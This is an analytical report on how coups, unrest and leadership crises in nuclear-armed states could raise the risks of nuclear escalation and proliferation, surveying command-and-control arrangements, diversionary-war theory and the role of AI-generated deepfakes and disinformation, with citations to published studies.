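# Domestic instability in nuclear-armed states and AI: the risks of escalation and proliferation

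## The question and how nuclear launch decisions are made

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Most have experienced, or may yet experience, a coup, mass unrest or a leadership struggle. Such domestic instability, which also includes splits within the army or ruling group and the collapse of the state, could make the use of a nuclear weapon more likely. It could also lead to proliferation, the spread of weapons, nuclear material or know-how to states or groups that lacked them. Artificial intelligence may increase either danger, chiefly because it makes false and persuasive content easy to produce.

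Suppose the president of a nuclear-armed state claims victory in an election that half the country thinks the government rigged. Crowds fill the capital, and several army units will not say whose orders they accept. A video spreads in which the head of the armed forces appears to announce that the army has taken charge of the nuclear arsenal. The video is an AI-generated fake, but it fools most people who see it. Intelligence officers in a neighboring nuclear-armed rival see the video too, and they have a few hours to advise their government.

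That country is in a legitimacy crisis, a period in which much of the public or elite denies a leader's right to rule. The clip is a deepfake, meaning realistic video, audio or imagery that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. It is also disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread to deceive. A protester who believes the clip and shares it is spreading misinformation, which is false or misleading content shared without intent to deceive. Whether any of this affects nuclear weapons depends heavily on factors that have little to do with AI, above all who can order a launch and who physically holds the weapons.

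### Who can order a launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to guard its nuclear weapons and to order or prevent their use. Outsiders know some of these systems much better than others. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), in *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, reported on a workshop of fifty specialists and warned that secrecy keeps outside researchers' claims "necessarily modest".

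The American system is the best documented. The president alone decides, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress. The president doesn't need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. If warning systems detected an attack, the president would join an emergency call with the defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs' chairman and other commanders, who would assess the attack and explain the options. The president would then choose among prepared war plans, which a military aide reportedly carries in a case known as the "football". Codes from a card known as the "biscuit" would confirm the president's identity. The order would go to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters that would carry it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that 250 separate systems on the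 ground, in the air and in space support this process.

Missiles from Russia would need about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts subtract the time for the mechanical steps and estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. A president considering using nuclear weapons first would not face that deadline. The United States has never promised not to use them first, and the laws of armed conflict are the only legal check on such an order.

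Officers have some room to object. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has written that they must follow orders that are legal and come from "competent authority". The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more probably lead to consultation and a changed order than to outright refusal. In a legitimacy crisis, the difficulty would be establishing whether the order came from competent authority. The codes only confirm that the person giving the order is the person who holds the card, and none of the published steps checks whether that person is still rightfully president.

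Published accounts disagree about who can launch Russia's nuclear weapons. Official doctrine reserves the decision to the president. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, adds that the president must act jointly with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and that each of the three has a communication device called a Cheget. But Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, report that most informed sources think any one of the three can launch, and that a launch does not technically require the president. In a coup, a quarrel between the president and the generals would block a launch if all three had to act together, but if any one of them could launch, it would leave several people able to start a nuclear war and the forces unsure whom to obey, a problem that arose during the Soviet coup of 1991.

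China's system is more centralised, though outsiders know less about it. All nuclear operations fall under the chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party controls the armed forces. Arceneaux writes that China keeps warheads apart from missiles in peacetime, at scattered sites, and that a political commissar releases them only on instructions from leaders of the commission and the Politburo. Sokolski and Tertrais call the procedures unclear and suppose that a group of senior party and military leaders would decide whether to launch. Arceneaux relies on a 2010 study of warhead storage, which predates the recent growth of China's arsenal, so China may no longer keep all its warheads apart from its missiles.

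Pakistan recently changed its rules, and observers disagree about what the change means. A National Command Authority under the prime minister controls the arsenal, and the Strategic Plans Division, a military organisation, acts as its secretariat. According to an opinion article in ThePrint, an Indian news site, under the older arrangement a committee of the authority would decide on a launch, and orders and authorisation codes would then pass through the Strategic Plans Division to the strategic forces commands. In November 2025 the 27th Amendment to the constitution made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, Chief of Defence Forces as well, and abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs. It also created a Commander of the National Strategic Command to oversee nuclear command. General Aamer Raza received that post in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes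 Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026).

The nuclear law followed in August. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the former chairman with the army chief throughout the older law and makes the strategic commander a member of the authority. The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026* (2026) reported that opposition members walked out of the vote after complaining that they had no time to study the legislation.

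Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) says the changes give Munir full command over the Strategic Plans Division. An article in Asia Times says the fundamentals have not changed and the prime minister remains chair. The article is right about the chairmanship, since no clause in the bill changes it. That does not mean the prime minister would prevail in a crisis. The strategic commander reports through the army's chain of command, according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, and Sokolski and Tertrais wrote in 2013 that few people doubted the military would have the final say. The amendment has probably done more to settle which officers make nuclear decisions than to settle whether civilians can make them.

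It is harder to judge how Pakistan's command system would work under strain. *Pakistan nuclear weapons 2023* (2023), a survey in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, notes that Pakistan publishes no regular account of its doctrine and that details usually come from retired officials speaking for themselves. A paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) adds that Pakistan has had no public debate about how well the system would handle a shift from peacetime to crisis or war.

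### Always and never

Every nuclear-armed state wants its weapons to work whenever a proper order comes, and never to go off otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other, which specialists call the always/never dilemma. A government that fears a surprise attack can let field commanders fire without approval from the capital, but then fewer people can stop a mistaken launch. It can instead lock the weapons away and require several approvals, though an enemy might then destroy the weapons or kill the leaders before anyone can respond.

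Delegation means letting commanders fire without a further order. It can involve the authority to use a weapon or the ability to use it, and a commander can have one without the other. A crew with an assembled missile and no code lock has the ability to fire, even if it has no authority to do so. Arceneaux argues that all states delegate the ability sooner or later, since somebody in uniform must eventually fire the weapon, and that states differ in when they delegate it.

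| Arrangement | When commanders gain the ability to launch | Weapons in peacetime | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | Before any crisis | Assembled, with few or no code locks | An accident, or a launch without permission |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Components close together, with locks that crews can bypass | A rival misreads the preparations; political control loosens |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis, after heavy fighting | Components far apart, with extensive locks | An enemy strike destroys the means to respond |

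Arceneaux puts Russia and North Korea in the conditional group and China in the assertive one. Assertive control is the safest of these arrangements for everyone else, and leaders typically adopt it because they distrust their own armed forces and may fear a coup. Arceneaux worries more about conditional control because preparations to use nuclear weapons begin just as confusion sets in, and a rival that sees warheads leaving storage may decide to strike first. Threats to the regime's survival can trigger these preparations, as can threats to territory, so domestic upheaval could also trigger them.

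States have often leaned towards "always". The United States and Britain both delegated launch authority in advance in the 1950s, according to Sokolski and Tertrais. In 1960 a congressional committee found that one eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine was the only protection for some American weapons in Europe. The discovery led to permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. The United States later offered the technology to Pakistan, which refused because it suspected a hidden way to disable its weapons. Pakistan built its own version, though its forces may be able to bypass the locks in a crisis.

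Custody, which is separate from delegation, is the physical possession and guarding of weapons and nuclear material. A mutinous unit that seizes a locked warhead has custody of it but cannot fire it. The unit could still use the warhead to bargain, sell it or remove its nuclear material. A breakdown of custody therefore affects the risk of proliferation more directly than early delegation does, while early delegation more directly affects the risk of use.

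### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the scale or intensity of a conflict. In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Chernavskikh and Palayer use the standard categories of deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. The disputed election could lead to any of the three. If the rival government concludes that an attack is coming and strikes first, it escalates deliberately. If it moves its missiles out of storage only as a precaution, but the other side mistakes this for the start of an attack and fires, the escalation is inadvertent because the government did not foresee this response. If a commander believes the clip and launches without permission, the escalation is accidental, a category that covers unauthorised acts as well as mistakes.

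The labels describe what the actor intended, even if that intention rests on a false belief. A leader who orders a strike because of a forged video has still escalated deliberately. Better locks and stricter procedures would do little to prevent such a strike, because they protect against launches the leader does not want.

Most of the SIPRI paper concerns AI inside armed forces, such as software that advises commanders or steers weapons. These systems may shorten the time for decisions or give bad advice, but they are a separate subject from fabricated content that circulates among the public, and evidence about one does not apply to the other.

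### From a false video to a nuclear decision

For AI-made content to raise nuclear danger by way of domestic upheaval, several things have to happen in turn:

1. The content reaches people who matter to the outcome, whether voters, soldiers or officials.
2. It changes what they believe or what they do.
3. The change deepens the upheaval, or makes a leader feel less secure.
4. Somebody then alters a decision about nuclear forces or the custody of weapons.
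5. A rival state reacts.

Each link can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Millions of people may watch a video and disbelieve it, or believe it and stay at home. A government may fall while the officers who guard its warheads keep working their usual shifts. If, purely for illustration, each link had an even chance of holding once the previous one had held, one episode in 32 would run to the end. The real probabilities are unknown, and there are so many fabricated clips that a small chance per clip might still add up. But evidence that people believe deepfakes concerns only the second link, so it cannot support the whole argument by itself. Proliferation does not require the last link, a foreign reaction, because guards could sell material from an abandoned depot without one.

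Upheaval could affect nuclear decisions in three ways. One is public pressure on a leader. For example, a forged video of a massacre might bring out crowds demanding revenge, and a president already in danger of losing office might find it politically risky to hold back. Where one person can order a launch, as in the United States, all of that pressure falls on them.

Upheaval could also split the people who control the weapons. False reports that the president has fled, or that a general has changed sides, may lead commanders to obey different superiors. The conflicting accounts of Russia's three Chegets matter most for this risk. Pakistan's recent changes could raise or lower it, since a single army chain of command leaves fewer officeholders who could turn against each other but provides less of a check if the army itself divides.

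A rival could also misread events, even if no one in the unstable country is fooled. Guards might move warheads away from a rioting city to keep them safe. A rival that sees the convoy, along with a video about a military takeover, could think the country is preparing to attack.

A fourth route is to deceive officials directly, which requires no domestic upheaval. Hayes and colleagues list counterfeit information about strikes, and the spoofing of systems that help commanders interpret events, among the problems that new technology may bring. Sokolski and Tertrais relate that in the early years of the French nuclear force, Charles de Gaulle assumed his commanders would know an order was genuine because they would recognise his voice. Software that copies voices would defeat that kind of check, whether or not the country was stable. A successful deception would therefore show a weakness in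 command systems, but it would not show that domestic instability is dangerous.

The next two sections explain the theory, first on upheaval and nuclear decisions and then on AI. Later sections cover historical cases, statistical studies, the record on proliferation, experiments, and false reports in real crises. The report separates evidence that upheaval raises nuclear risk from evidence that AI causes or worsens upheaval, because either could be true without the other.

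## How political upheaval could change a leader's nuclear decisions

A president who may lose office next month has different incentives in a foreign crisis than one who expects to govern for years. Political scientists disagree about the effect of this insecurity. An insecure leader might start a conflict to win back support, or refuse to back down for fear of looking weak. The same leader might also avoid war because it would mean mobilizing restless soldiers, and might lock up the country's warheads to keep them away from rivals. Most of these theories were developed to explain conventional wars, so they need adjusting for the far greater harm a nuclear war would cause.

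### Conflict abroad as a remedy at home

Diversionary conflict is a foreign confrontation that a leader begins or prolongs to gain strength at home. The idea is based on the common observation that people tend to unite when outsiders threaten them. Suppose a president facing protests over a disputed election provokes a quarrel with a neighboring state. The quarrel pushes the election out of the news, critics start to look disloyal, and officers who were considering changing sides hesitate to desert their commander-in-chief during a crisis.

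"Gambling for resurrection" is a more desperate version, in which the leader expects to fall unless something dramatic happens. Since the leader would probably lose office even without a defeat abroad, they care mainly about the chance of a great success, however slim. A secure leader would refuse the same gamble because they could lose an office that was otherwise safe. Similar reasoning can prolong a war, since a government that expects to fall once it admits defeat has a motive to keep fighting even when it is unlikely to win.

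Argentina in 1982 is the usual example of a government starting a conflict abroad while facing unrest at home. Its military junta faced a failing economy and large protests when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain on 2 April. Crowds cheered the junta in Buenos Aires, where people had marched against it three days earlier. British forces retook the islands in June, and the junta's leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power within days. Britain's nuclear weapons did not prevent the invasion, presumably because the junta thought Britain would never use them over the islands. How much the unrest contributed to the invasion is debatable, because the navy had long wanted the islands and planning began before the largest protests.

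Critics of diversionary theory point out that a leader in trouble usually has less risky options, such as arresting opponents or giving them some of what they want. The surge of support may fade within weeks, and it may never come if the public suspects a trick. Foreign governments also follow the news and can avoid being drawn into a quarrel with a struggling leader. A leader who fears a coup has another reason to avoid war, because it gives generals troops, attention and perhaps a popular victory. A later section covers the statistical tests of the theory.

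Gambling for resurrection makes sense only if defeat would leave the leader little worse off than losing office would. A ruler who could retire abroad today, but would face execution after a lost war, still has much to lose. Nuclear war could also kill the leader and destroy the country the leader hoped to keep ruling.

### Adding nuclear weapons to the calculation

A simple calculation, offered purely as an illustration, shows how nuclear weapons could change the leader's choice. Suppose a leader in a crisis can either escalate or back down. Let *r* be the chance of keeping office after escalating and *s* the chance of keeping it after backing down. Let *v* be the value of office to the leader, *p* the extra chance of nuclear war that escalation brings, and *L* the cost of that war to the leader. Leaving aside any nuclear danger that exists either way, escalating is worth *rv* − *pL* and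 backing down is worth *sv*. The leader therefore escalates if

(*r* − *s*)*v* > *pL*.

With *r* = 0.5, *s* = 0.2, *v* = 1 and *p* = 0.01, escalating gains the leader 0.3 in expected value from staying in office. If *L* is 20, the expected cost of nuclear war is 0.2 and the leader escalates. If *L* is 50, the expected cost is 0.5 and the leader backs down. The gain and the expected cost are equal when *L* is 30.

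Nuclear deterrence can cancel the diversionary motive in this way, because even a one-in-a-hundred risk of a terrible enough war can outweigh everything the leader hopes to gain at home. Insecurity matters only if escalating would improve the leader's chances of staying in office. A secure leader who would keep office with probability 0.95 after escalating and 0.9 after backing down gains just 0.05 by escalating, and would back down in both versions of the example. A leader certain to fall either way gains nothing and would also back down. The most dangerous leader in the example is one who could survive politically by escalating but probably not by backing down.

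Deterrence can still fail to cancel the motive, as a few changes to the numbers show. Each row below keeps *L* at 50.

| Change to the example | Gain from escalating | Expected cost of nuclear war | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.3 | 0.5 | Back down |
| The leader believes *p* is only 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.25 | Escalate |
| Losing office would mean prison, so *v* is 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Escalate |
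| A public threat makes retreat costlier, so *s* is 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Back down |
| The same public threat, and the leader believes *p* is 0.0075 | 0.4 | 0.375 | Escalate |

The leader's estimate of *p* is probably the weakest point, because nobody can measure *p*. A leader confident of controlling a crisis may treat the risk as negligible. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, describe the stability-instability paradox: two states that can destroy each other may fight more small conflicts, since each expects the fear of nuclear war to keep them small. In 2019 India became the first nuclear-armed state to bomb the undisputed territory of another when its aircraft struck mainland Pakistan. Narang and Sagan do not present the strike as a diversion, but a leader looking for one might choose a similar limited operation.

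The cost *L* also varies. It is lower if the opponent has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, or if the leader expects to die after losing power and so has less to lose from war.

The same arithmetic makes a deliberate nuclear launch look very unattractive. If escalating meant certain nuclear war, *p* would be 1, and even with *L* at 20 the leader would have to value office about 67 times as highly as in the example for escalation to be worthwhile. Domestic insecurity therefore gives leaders a much stronger motive to start or prolong a risky confrontation than to order a nuclear strike on a state that can strike back. If such a confrontation did end in nuclear war, the cause would more likely be inadvertent or accidental escalation than a deliberate launch.

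### Public threats and the cost of retreat

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. They can help prevent a war by making threats more believable. A rival has little reason to believe a private threat, because the leader can drop it without embarrassment. A public threat is more credible because a leader who was bluffing would hesitate to risk their standing by making it. If the rival concludes that the leader means it, the rival may give way and end the crisis.

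In the calculation above, a public threat lowers *s*, the chance of surviving a retreat. If the rival does not back down, a leader who preferred retreat before making the threat may then prefer to escalate. The danger is greatest when both leaders have made public threats and each is waiting for the other to retreat.

Upheaval could make such threats more or less believable. A leader who might stay in office, but not after a humiliating retreat, has a strong reason to carry out the threat. A leader whom everyone expects to fall soon has little to lose by retreating, and rivals may doubt that he or she will be in power long enough to act. In a personalist regime, a dictatorship in which one person holds power with few checks, hardly anyone can punish the ruler for backing down. Unrest may change that if it encourages generals who were already looking for an excuse to move against the ruler.

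Many leaders avoid being trapped by their own threats by keeping them vague. The public may also care more about staying out of a war than about consistency, and a leader can retreat while claiming to have won. Such a retreat may be getting harder to disguise. In a chapter of Narang and Sagan's volume, the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that analysts using satellite images and other public sources can now expose the convenient fictions that once let governments end crises without losing face. The editors add that these fictions are easier to spread on closed chat services but harder to maintain on open platforms.

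### The rival's temptation to act

Upheaval in one country also changes its rivals' incentives. A rival may see an opportunity to seize territory while the country's army is divided. It may also fear that if the government collapses, its weapons might pass to a more hostile faction or to officers who obey nobody, and striking now could look safer than waiting. Fear is probably the more dangerous motive in a nuclear crisis, because it can affect even a government that does not want to take advantage of its neighbor.

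An attack, however, might reunite the country whose divisions it was meant to exploit. It would also have to destroy nearly every nuclear weapon, since a single surviving weapon could destroy a city. Christopher Clary, another contributor to Narang and Sagan's volume, doubts that any leader could be confident of destroying that many. In the month after the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors identified 21 facilities connected with Iraq's nuclear programme. American planners had identified only eight of them when the fighting stopped, despite months of intense surveillance. Clary concludes that this kind of uncertainty makes leaders cautious deep in a crisis.

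Clary is less reassuring about the early stages, when a government that fears attack will want to scatter its weapons quickly. Its rival may be tempted to strike while the weapons are still at known bases, even if the government is moving them only to protect them from unrest.

Leaders may also have trouble telling a domestic threat from a foreign one. Arceneaux lists a foreign threat to Vladimir Putin's regime among the dangers that might prompt Russia to use nuclear weapons. Under North Korea's nuclear doctrine, an imminent attack on Kim Jong Un is grounds for using them. When protesters fill the capital and foreign officials call for the ruler to step down, the ruler could see both as parts of one plan. In 2018 John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, spoke of a "Libya model" for talks with North Korea, seven years after foreign air power had helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar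 Gaddafi. Arceneaux recommends avoiding such language, but expects words alone to reassure an adversary only a little if large foreign forces remain near its border.

### Fear of coups and control of the arsenal

Leaders decide long before any crisis how far to trust their armed forces with nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s, the political scientist Peter Feaver proposed that this trust explains much of the difference between command systems. Governments with obedient armies can delegate control to commanders, while those that fear their officers keep tight control so that no domestic rival can use the weapons for political gain.

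Arceneaux, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, objects that this explanation fails in South Asia, where it ought to work best. India delegates the ability to fire nuclear weapons very late, even though its army has never challenged civilian rule, while Pakistan, whose army has taken power four times, plans to give field commanders that ability early in a crisis.

Arceneaux instead proposes three variables, considered in order. The first is whether the state has a nearby adversary with far stronger conventional forces. Such a state needs to make early nuclear use look likely, which favors delegation. The second is whether coups, rebellion or mass protest seriously threaten the regime. Such threats favor central control. A state under both pressures adopts conditional control as a compromise. If a state faces neither, its choice depends on the third variable, its usual relationship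 with the military. Armed forces generally want to hold the weapons themselves, and they do so where they have enough autonomy.

| State | Stronger neighboring adversary? | Serious domestic threat to the regime? | Military autonomy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | No | Low | Assertive |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes | Not needed for the prediction | Conditional |
| United Kingdom | No | No | High | Delegative |
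| South Africa under apartheid | No | Yes | Not needed for the prediction | Assertive |

Central control of nuclear weapons appeals to a leader who fears a coup because it denies potential plotters a source of power, keeps a symbol of national authority in the leader's hands, and makes theft harder. Arceneaux adds that such a leader can keep the conventional army weak and rely on a centrally managed nuclear force to deter foreign enemies. Weakening the army may protect the leader from the generals, but it also leaves the country with fewer non-nuclear ways to resist an invasion.

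Pakistan faces both pressures. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked in the organisation that manages the arsenal, told Arceneaux that Indian forces could break through decisively within one or two weeks. India has spent an average of about $44 billion a year on its military since 1998, compared with Pakistan's $8 billion. So Pakistan stores the parts of its warheads close together, by some estimates no more than ten kilometres apart, and a field commander who has lost contact with headquarters appears able to authorise their use. In peacetime the parts stay separate, and officials screen everyone in the nuclear programme every two years. But the army that carried out the coups also controls the weapons, so central control has done more to protect the army's position against civilian politicians than to protect governments from the army.

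In India, the civilian atomic energy department kept the nuclear cores until at least the mid-2000s, and a defence research agency kept the triggers. The armed forces had only the aircraft and missiles. Arceneaux attributes this arrangement to the military's low autonomy, since India's political system faced no serious domestic threat. Yet Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, told Arceneaux that politicians feared nuclear weapons would give officers a way to challenge civilian authority. India's civilians seem to have guarded against a coup even though none was likely, so it is hard to separate the effect of low military autonomy from the effect of fear of a coup.

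British governments have shown far more trust in their officers. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", kept in a safe aboard every missile submarine, with orders for the commander to follow if contact with the government is lost. No code lock stops the crew from firing. The Ministry of Defence argues that locks are unnecessary because a launch needs so many people acting together. Arceneaux attributes this arrangement to the military's long-standing autonomy rather than fear of invasion, since the English Channel and allied forces on the continent made a sudden Soviet conquest unlikely. The same arrangement would be much riskier in a country where naval officers were taking sides in a struggle for power.

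South Africa went to the other extreme. It built six air-dropped bombs in the 1980s and had dismantled its arsenal by 1991. Arceneaux and Feaver describe its procedures in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's volume. The president had to send simultaneous orders to the defence and energy ministers, who passed codes along parallel chains of command. Each bomb was stored as two halves in separate vaults, and a mechanical lock blocked the nuclear reaction. Arceneaux's dissertation, *Beyond the Rubicon* (2019), draws on interviews with South African officials and treats the country as one of three main cases, alongside India and Pakistan.

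The unrest of apartheid's last years could explain these precautions, but South Africa would probably have kept tight control anyway, because it faced no major foreign threat and planned to use its weapons only late in a conflict. China's case is stronger evidence that upheaval encourages central control. During the Cultural Revolution, the political turmoil that began in 1966, its leaders tightened control even though a border conflict with the nuclear-armed Soviet Union gave them reason to delegate it. France's case is evidence against this, because a coup attempt that affected its nuclear programme did not lead to comparably tight control.

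Arceneaux reports that the three variables correctly predict nine of the ten cases. That is a good record, but the sample is very small, and Arceneaux already knew how most of the cases had turned out when choosing the variables. Arceneaux and Feaver are more guarded in their joint chapter. They find that each explanation alone has a mixed record, and they call for more research on states such as Pakistan and North Korea, where foreign and domestic pressures pull in opposite directions.

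In *Powers to Hurt*, a George Washington University dissertation, Radzinsky (2020) argues that leaders setting nuclear safeguards respond to threats to their own political survival as well as to foreign threats. They also respond to nuclear "close calls", frightening episodes that make runaway escalation seem more likely. A leader who has lived through one may come to fear a loose safeguard as much as a foreign attack. This would explain why some states have kept or strengthened their safeguards under severe foreign threat, when most specialists expect states to loosen them. Paired studies of American and Soviet decisions, from the years before the Cuban Missile Crisis to the early 1970s, support the argument. Both superpowers had working governments, so the studies offer limited guidance on a state whose army is breaking apart.

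Tight control lowers the risk that a mutinous officer will fire a weapon. It also tends to be safe if a coup paralyses the capital, because no orders or codes go out and the weapons most likely stay where they are. A foreign crisis during the upheaval makes tight control harder to maintain, because leaders who fear a strike on the capital have a strong reason to hand over the ability to fire before an attack comes. They would be giving it to the officers they had distrusted and kept away from the weapons, when those officers' loyalty was most in doubt.

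Arceneaux and Feaver note that Saddam Hussein, who had good reason to fear a coup, appears to have given commanders the ability in advance to use chemical weapons if an attack destroyed Iraq's leadership. This suggests that a ruler who distrusts the army can still give it more control over weapons when foreign attack seems the greater danger. The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose, because chemical weapons are easier to use and far less destructive.

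### Whether nuclear weapons make leaders cautious

The theories so far assume that leaders weigh the consequences of their decisions, and Kenneth Waltz believed that nuclear weapons make those consequences impossible to ignore. In a 1981 paper, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz argued that more nuclear-armed states might make the world safer. He reasoned that no conquest is worth losing one's own cities, and that a leader can fear retaliation without being certain of it. He thought this applied even to brutal dictators, because they want a country left to rule. Waltz also expected states to grow more careful with experience, since the slow spread of the weapons "gives states time to learn to live with them".

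Narang and Sagan accept that nuclear weapons have made leaders cautious, but doubt that this caution is dependable. Waltz assumes that each side's weapons can survive an attack, that governments are stable enough to keep control of them, and that leaders judge costs sensibly. Narang and Sagan think the newer nuclear powers may not meet these conditions. They describe Pakistan's regime as unstable and North Korea's as personalist, and say both have fewer resources than the superpowers had for managing weapons safely.

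Rose McDermott, a contributor to the volume, argues that personalist rulers are more prone to narcissism, paranoia and a desire for revenge, and may take bigger risks. Their position adds to the danger, because subordinates tell them what they want to hear and few people can overrule them. In the earlier calculation, flattery may lead a ruler to underestimate *p*, while the prospect of death after losing power raises *v*. Narang and Sagan write that Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022 was probably a result of this kind of isolation. The invasion is good evidence that an isolated ruler can badly misjudge a conventional war, but weaker evidence about how such a ruler would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

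History gives Waltz some support. Arceneaux and Feaver acknowledge that no regional nuclear power has used a weapon by accident or without permission, and none of these powers' crises has ended in nuclear war. Narang and Sagan suggest that large party and military bureaucracies restrained Stalin and Mao. But Mao attacked much of the Chinese bureaucracy during the Cultural Revolution, and China still did not use its weapons. The absence of nuclear war is only partly reassuring, because even if the risk had been 1 per cent every year, there would have been about a 45 per cent chance of getting through 80 years without one.

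Nuclear-armed states can be careful to avoid a nuclear war and still build the forces and provoke the crises that make one possible. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review essay in the Texas National Security Review, discusses four books whose authors point out that such states, the United States above all, keep competing when Waltz's reasoning implies they could relax. One of them, Brendan Green, includes domestic politics among the causes and draws on American records from the Nixon, Ford and Carter years.

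Waltz's expectation that states learn caution is especially doubtful where governments change by force. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller argue in Narang and Sagan's volume that secrecy and military habits make governments poor at learning about nuclear weapons, and that people who survive a crisis often credit their own skill when they were lucky. New leaders can also discard what their predecessors learned. A coup or revolution could bring in people who have never managed a nuclear crisis, though less experience would be lost in a country such as Pakistan, where the army controls the weapons whoever governs.

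## How AI is expected to add to the danger

Insecure leaders have the incentives described above with or without AI. AI could add to the danger by helping to cause upheaval, or by giving soldiers, officials and foreign governments a false picture of it. Nuclear specialists have written mostly about the second risk, starting with social media several years before AI could generate convincing videos from text descriptions.

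### Social media in a nuclear crisis

*Retweets to Midnight* (Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas, 2020), the opening chapter of *Three Tweets to Midnight*, describes how the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 might have unfolded with modern media. In this scenario, amateur analysts find the Soviet missiles in commercial satellite images four days before President Kennedy actually saw the evidence, and the pictures alarm millions of people. Pentagon officials who want an invasion leak the plan through anonymous accounts to make Kennedy drop the naval blockade. Under that pressure, Kennedy might have lost the freedom to choose which of Nikita Khrushchev's letters to answer, a choice that helped end the real crisis.

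Jablanski and colleagues expect manipulated information to stir up the public, which then presses leaders to act. It could also confuse leaders, who might freeze or act on reports that nobody has analysed. Kelly Greenhill, another contributor to the book, argues that rumors and propaganda can create a resolve to fight and can trap leaders who have repeated them in public. Jeffrey Lewis describes a case in which Russian official sources spread a false story that American missile defense sites in Poland and Romania could house nuclear missiles for killing Russia's leaders, and Russia's own arms control negotiators came to believe it.

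The evidence on the wider public is weaker. Jablanski and colleagues call it "suggestive, but not dispositive", because social media may only reveal opinions that people already held. In the same book, Ben O'Loughlin doubts that disinformation can easily penetrate long-standing social networks, though it could be a powerful tool for mobilizing people. Mobilizing may be enough for domestic upheaval, since the organiser of an uprising only has to get supporters into the streets on the same night, without converting opponents.

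In "Thermonuclear Twitter?", a chapter of Narang and Sagan's volume, Vipin Narang and Heather Williams argue that social media could either escalate or calm a crisis between newer nuclear powers. It could raise audience costs, the political penalty leaders face for backing down, or help both governments claim victory and stop.

Rebecca Hersman, a nuclear policy specialist, was more worried. The strategist Herman Kahn had described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, which two sides climb more or less in order. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (Hersman, 2020) suggests that an information attack could instead open a "wormhole", suddenly taking the two sides from quarrels well below armed conflict to a nuclear crisis, with no conventional war in between. A state might spread forgeries or stir up unrest in a rival country because this seems safer than sending troops. But the rival's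 leaders might see an attempt to remove them from power and respond as they would to a military strike on the capital, which would have the same aim.

Hersman describes a "fake-out", in which leaders believe a forgery and act before anyone exposes it. In another version, leaders know that a story is false or incomplete but still act too early, or fail to act, because the public believes it and the leaders feel politically weak. Domestic instability matters most in the second case, since a secure leader could wait for the truth to come out. Secrecy makes waiting harder, because the public knows very little about how nuclear command works and a government cannot easily publish the details that would disprove rumors that it has lost control of its weapons.

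Russia's campaign during the 2016 American election is a reason to doubt that information attacks lead to the sudden "wormhole" escalation that Hersman describes. The campaign targeted the politics of a nuclear-armed state, and the United States responded with sanctions and expelled diplomats. Hersman, however, is worried about a similar campaign during a military crisis, when leaders have less time to decide and more reason to expect the worst.

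### More forgeries and less time

In March 2026, Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher and co-author of *Retweets to Midnight*, extended the argument to generative AI in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He points out that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can produce enormous volumes of text, and that AI can increasingly produce images and video. These tools take little skill to use, so many more people could try to mislead a government during a crisis. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) quotes Lin's list of likely effects: AI amplifies disinformation, overloads analysts, leaves less time for decisions and exploits weaknesses in the people and institutions that run nuclear command and control.

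Lin examines three hypothetical scenarios, which a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists as a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe. In these scenarios, AI shapes what each side perceives, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals nuclear-armed states use to show their intentions. All three start with tension between states, so they concern rivals misreading each other more than upheaval inside a country.

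Lin also writes that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. Outsiders can hardly check this, because governments keep such briefings secret. The scenarios make the danger easier to imagine but don't show how likely it is.

Accurate information can mislead as well. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) starts from psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of people who suffer. It describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner, with no further deaths among American troops. Of the participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent supported it,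 compared with 27.6 per cent of those told that it would kill 2 million.

Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, mostly because the smaller strike now looked moderate. The casualty figures were explicit throughout, so better information would not have corrected the error.

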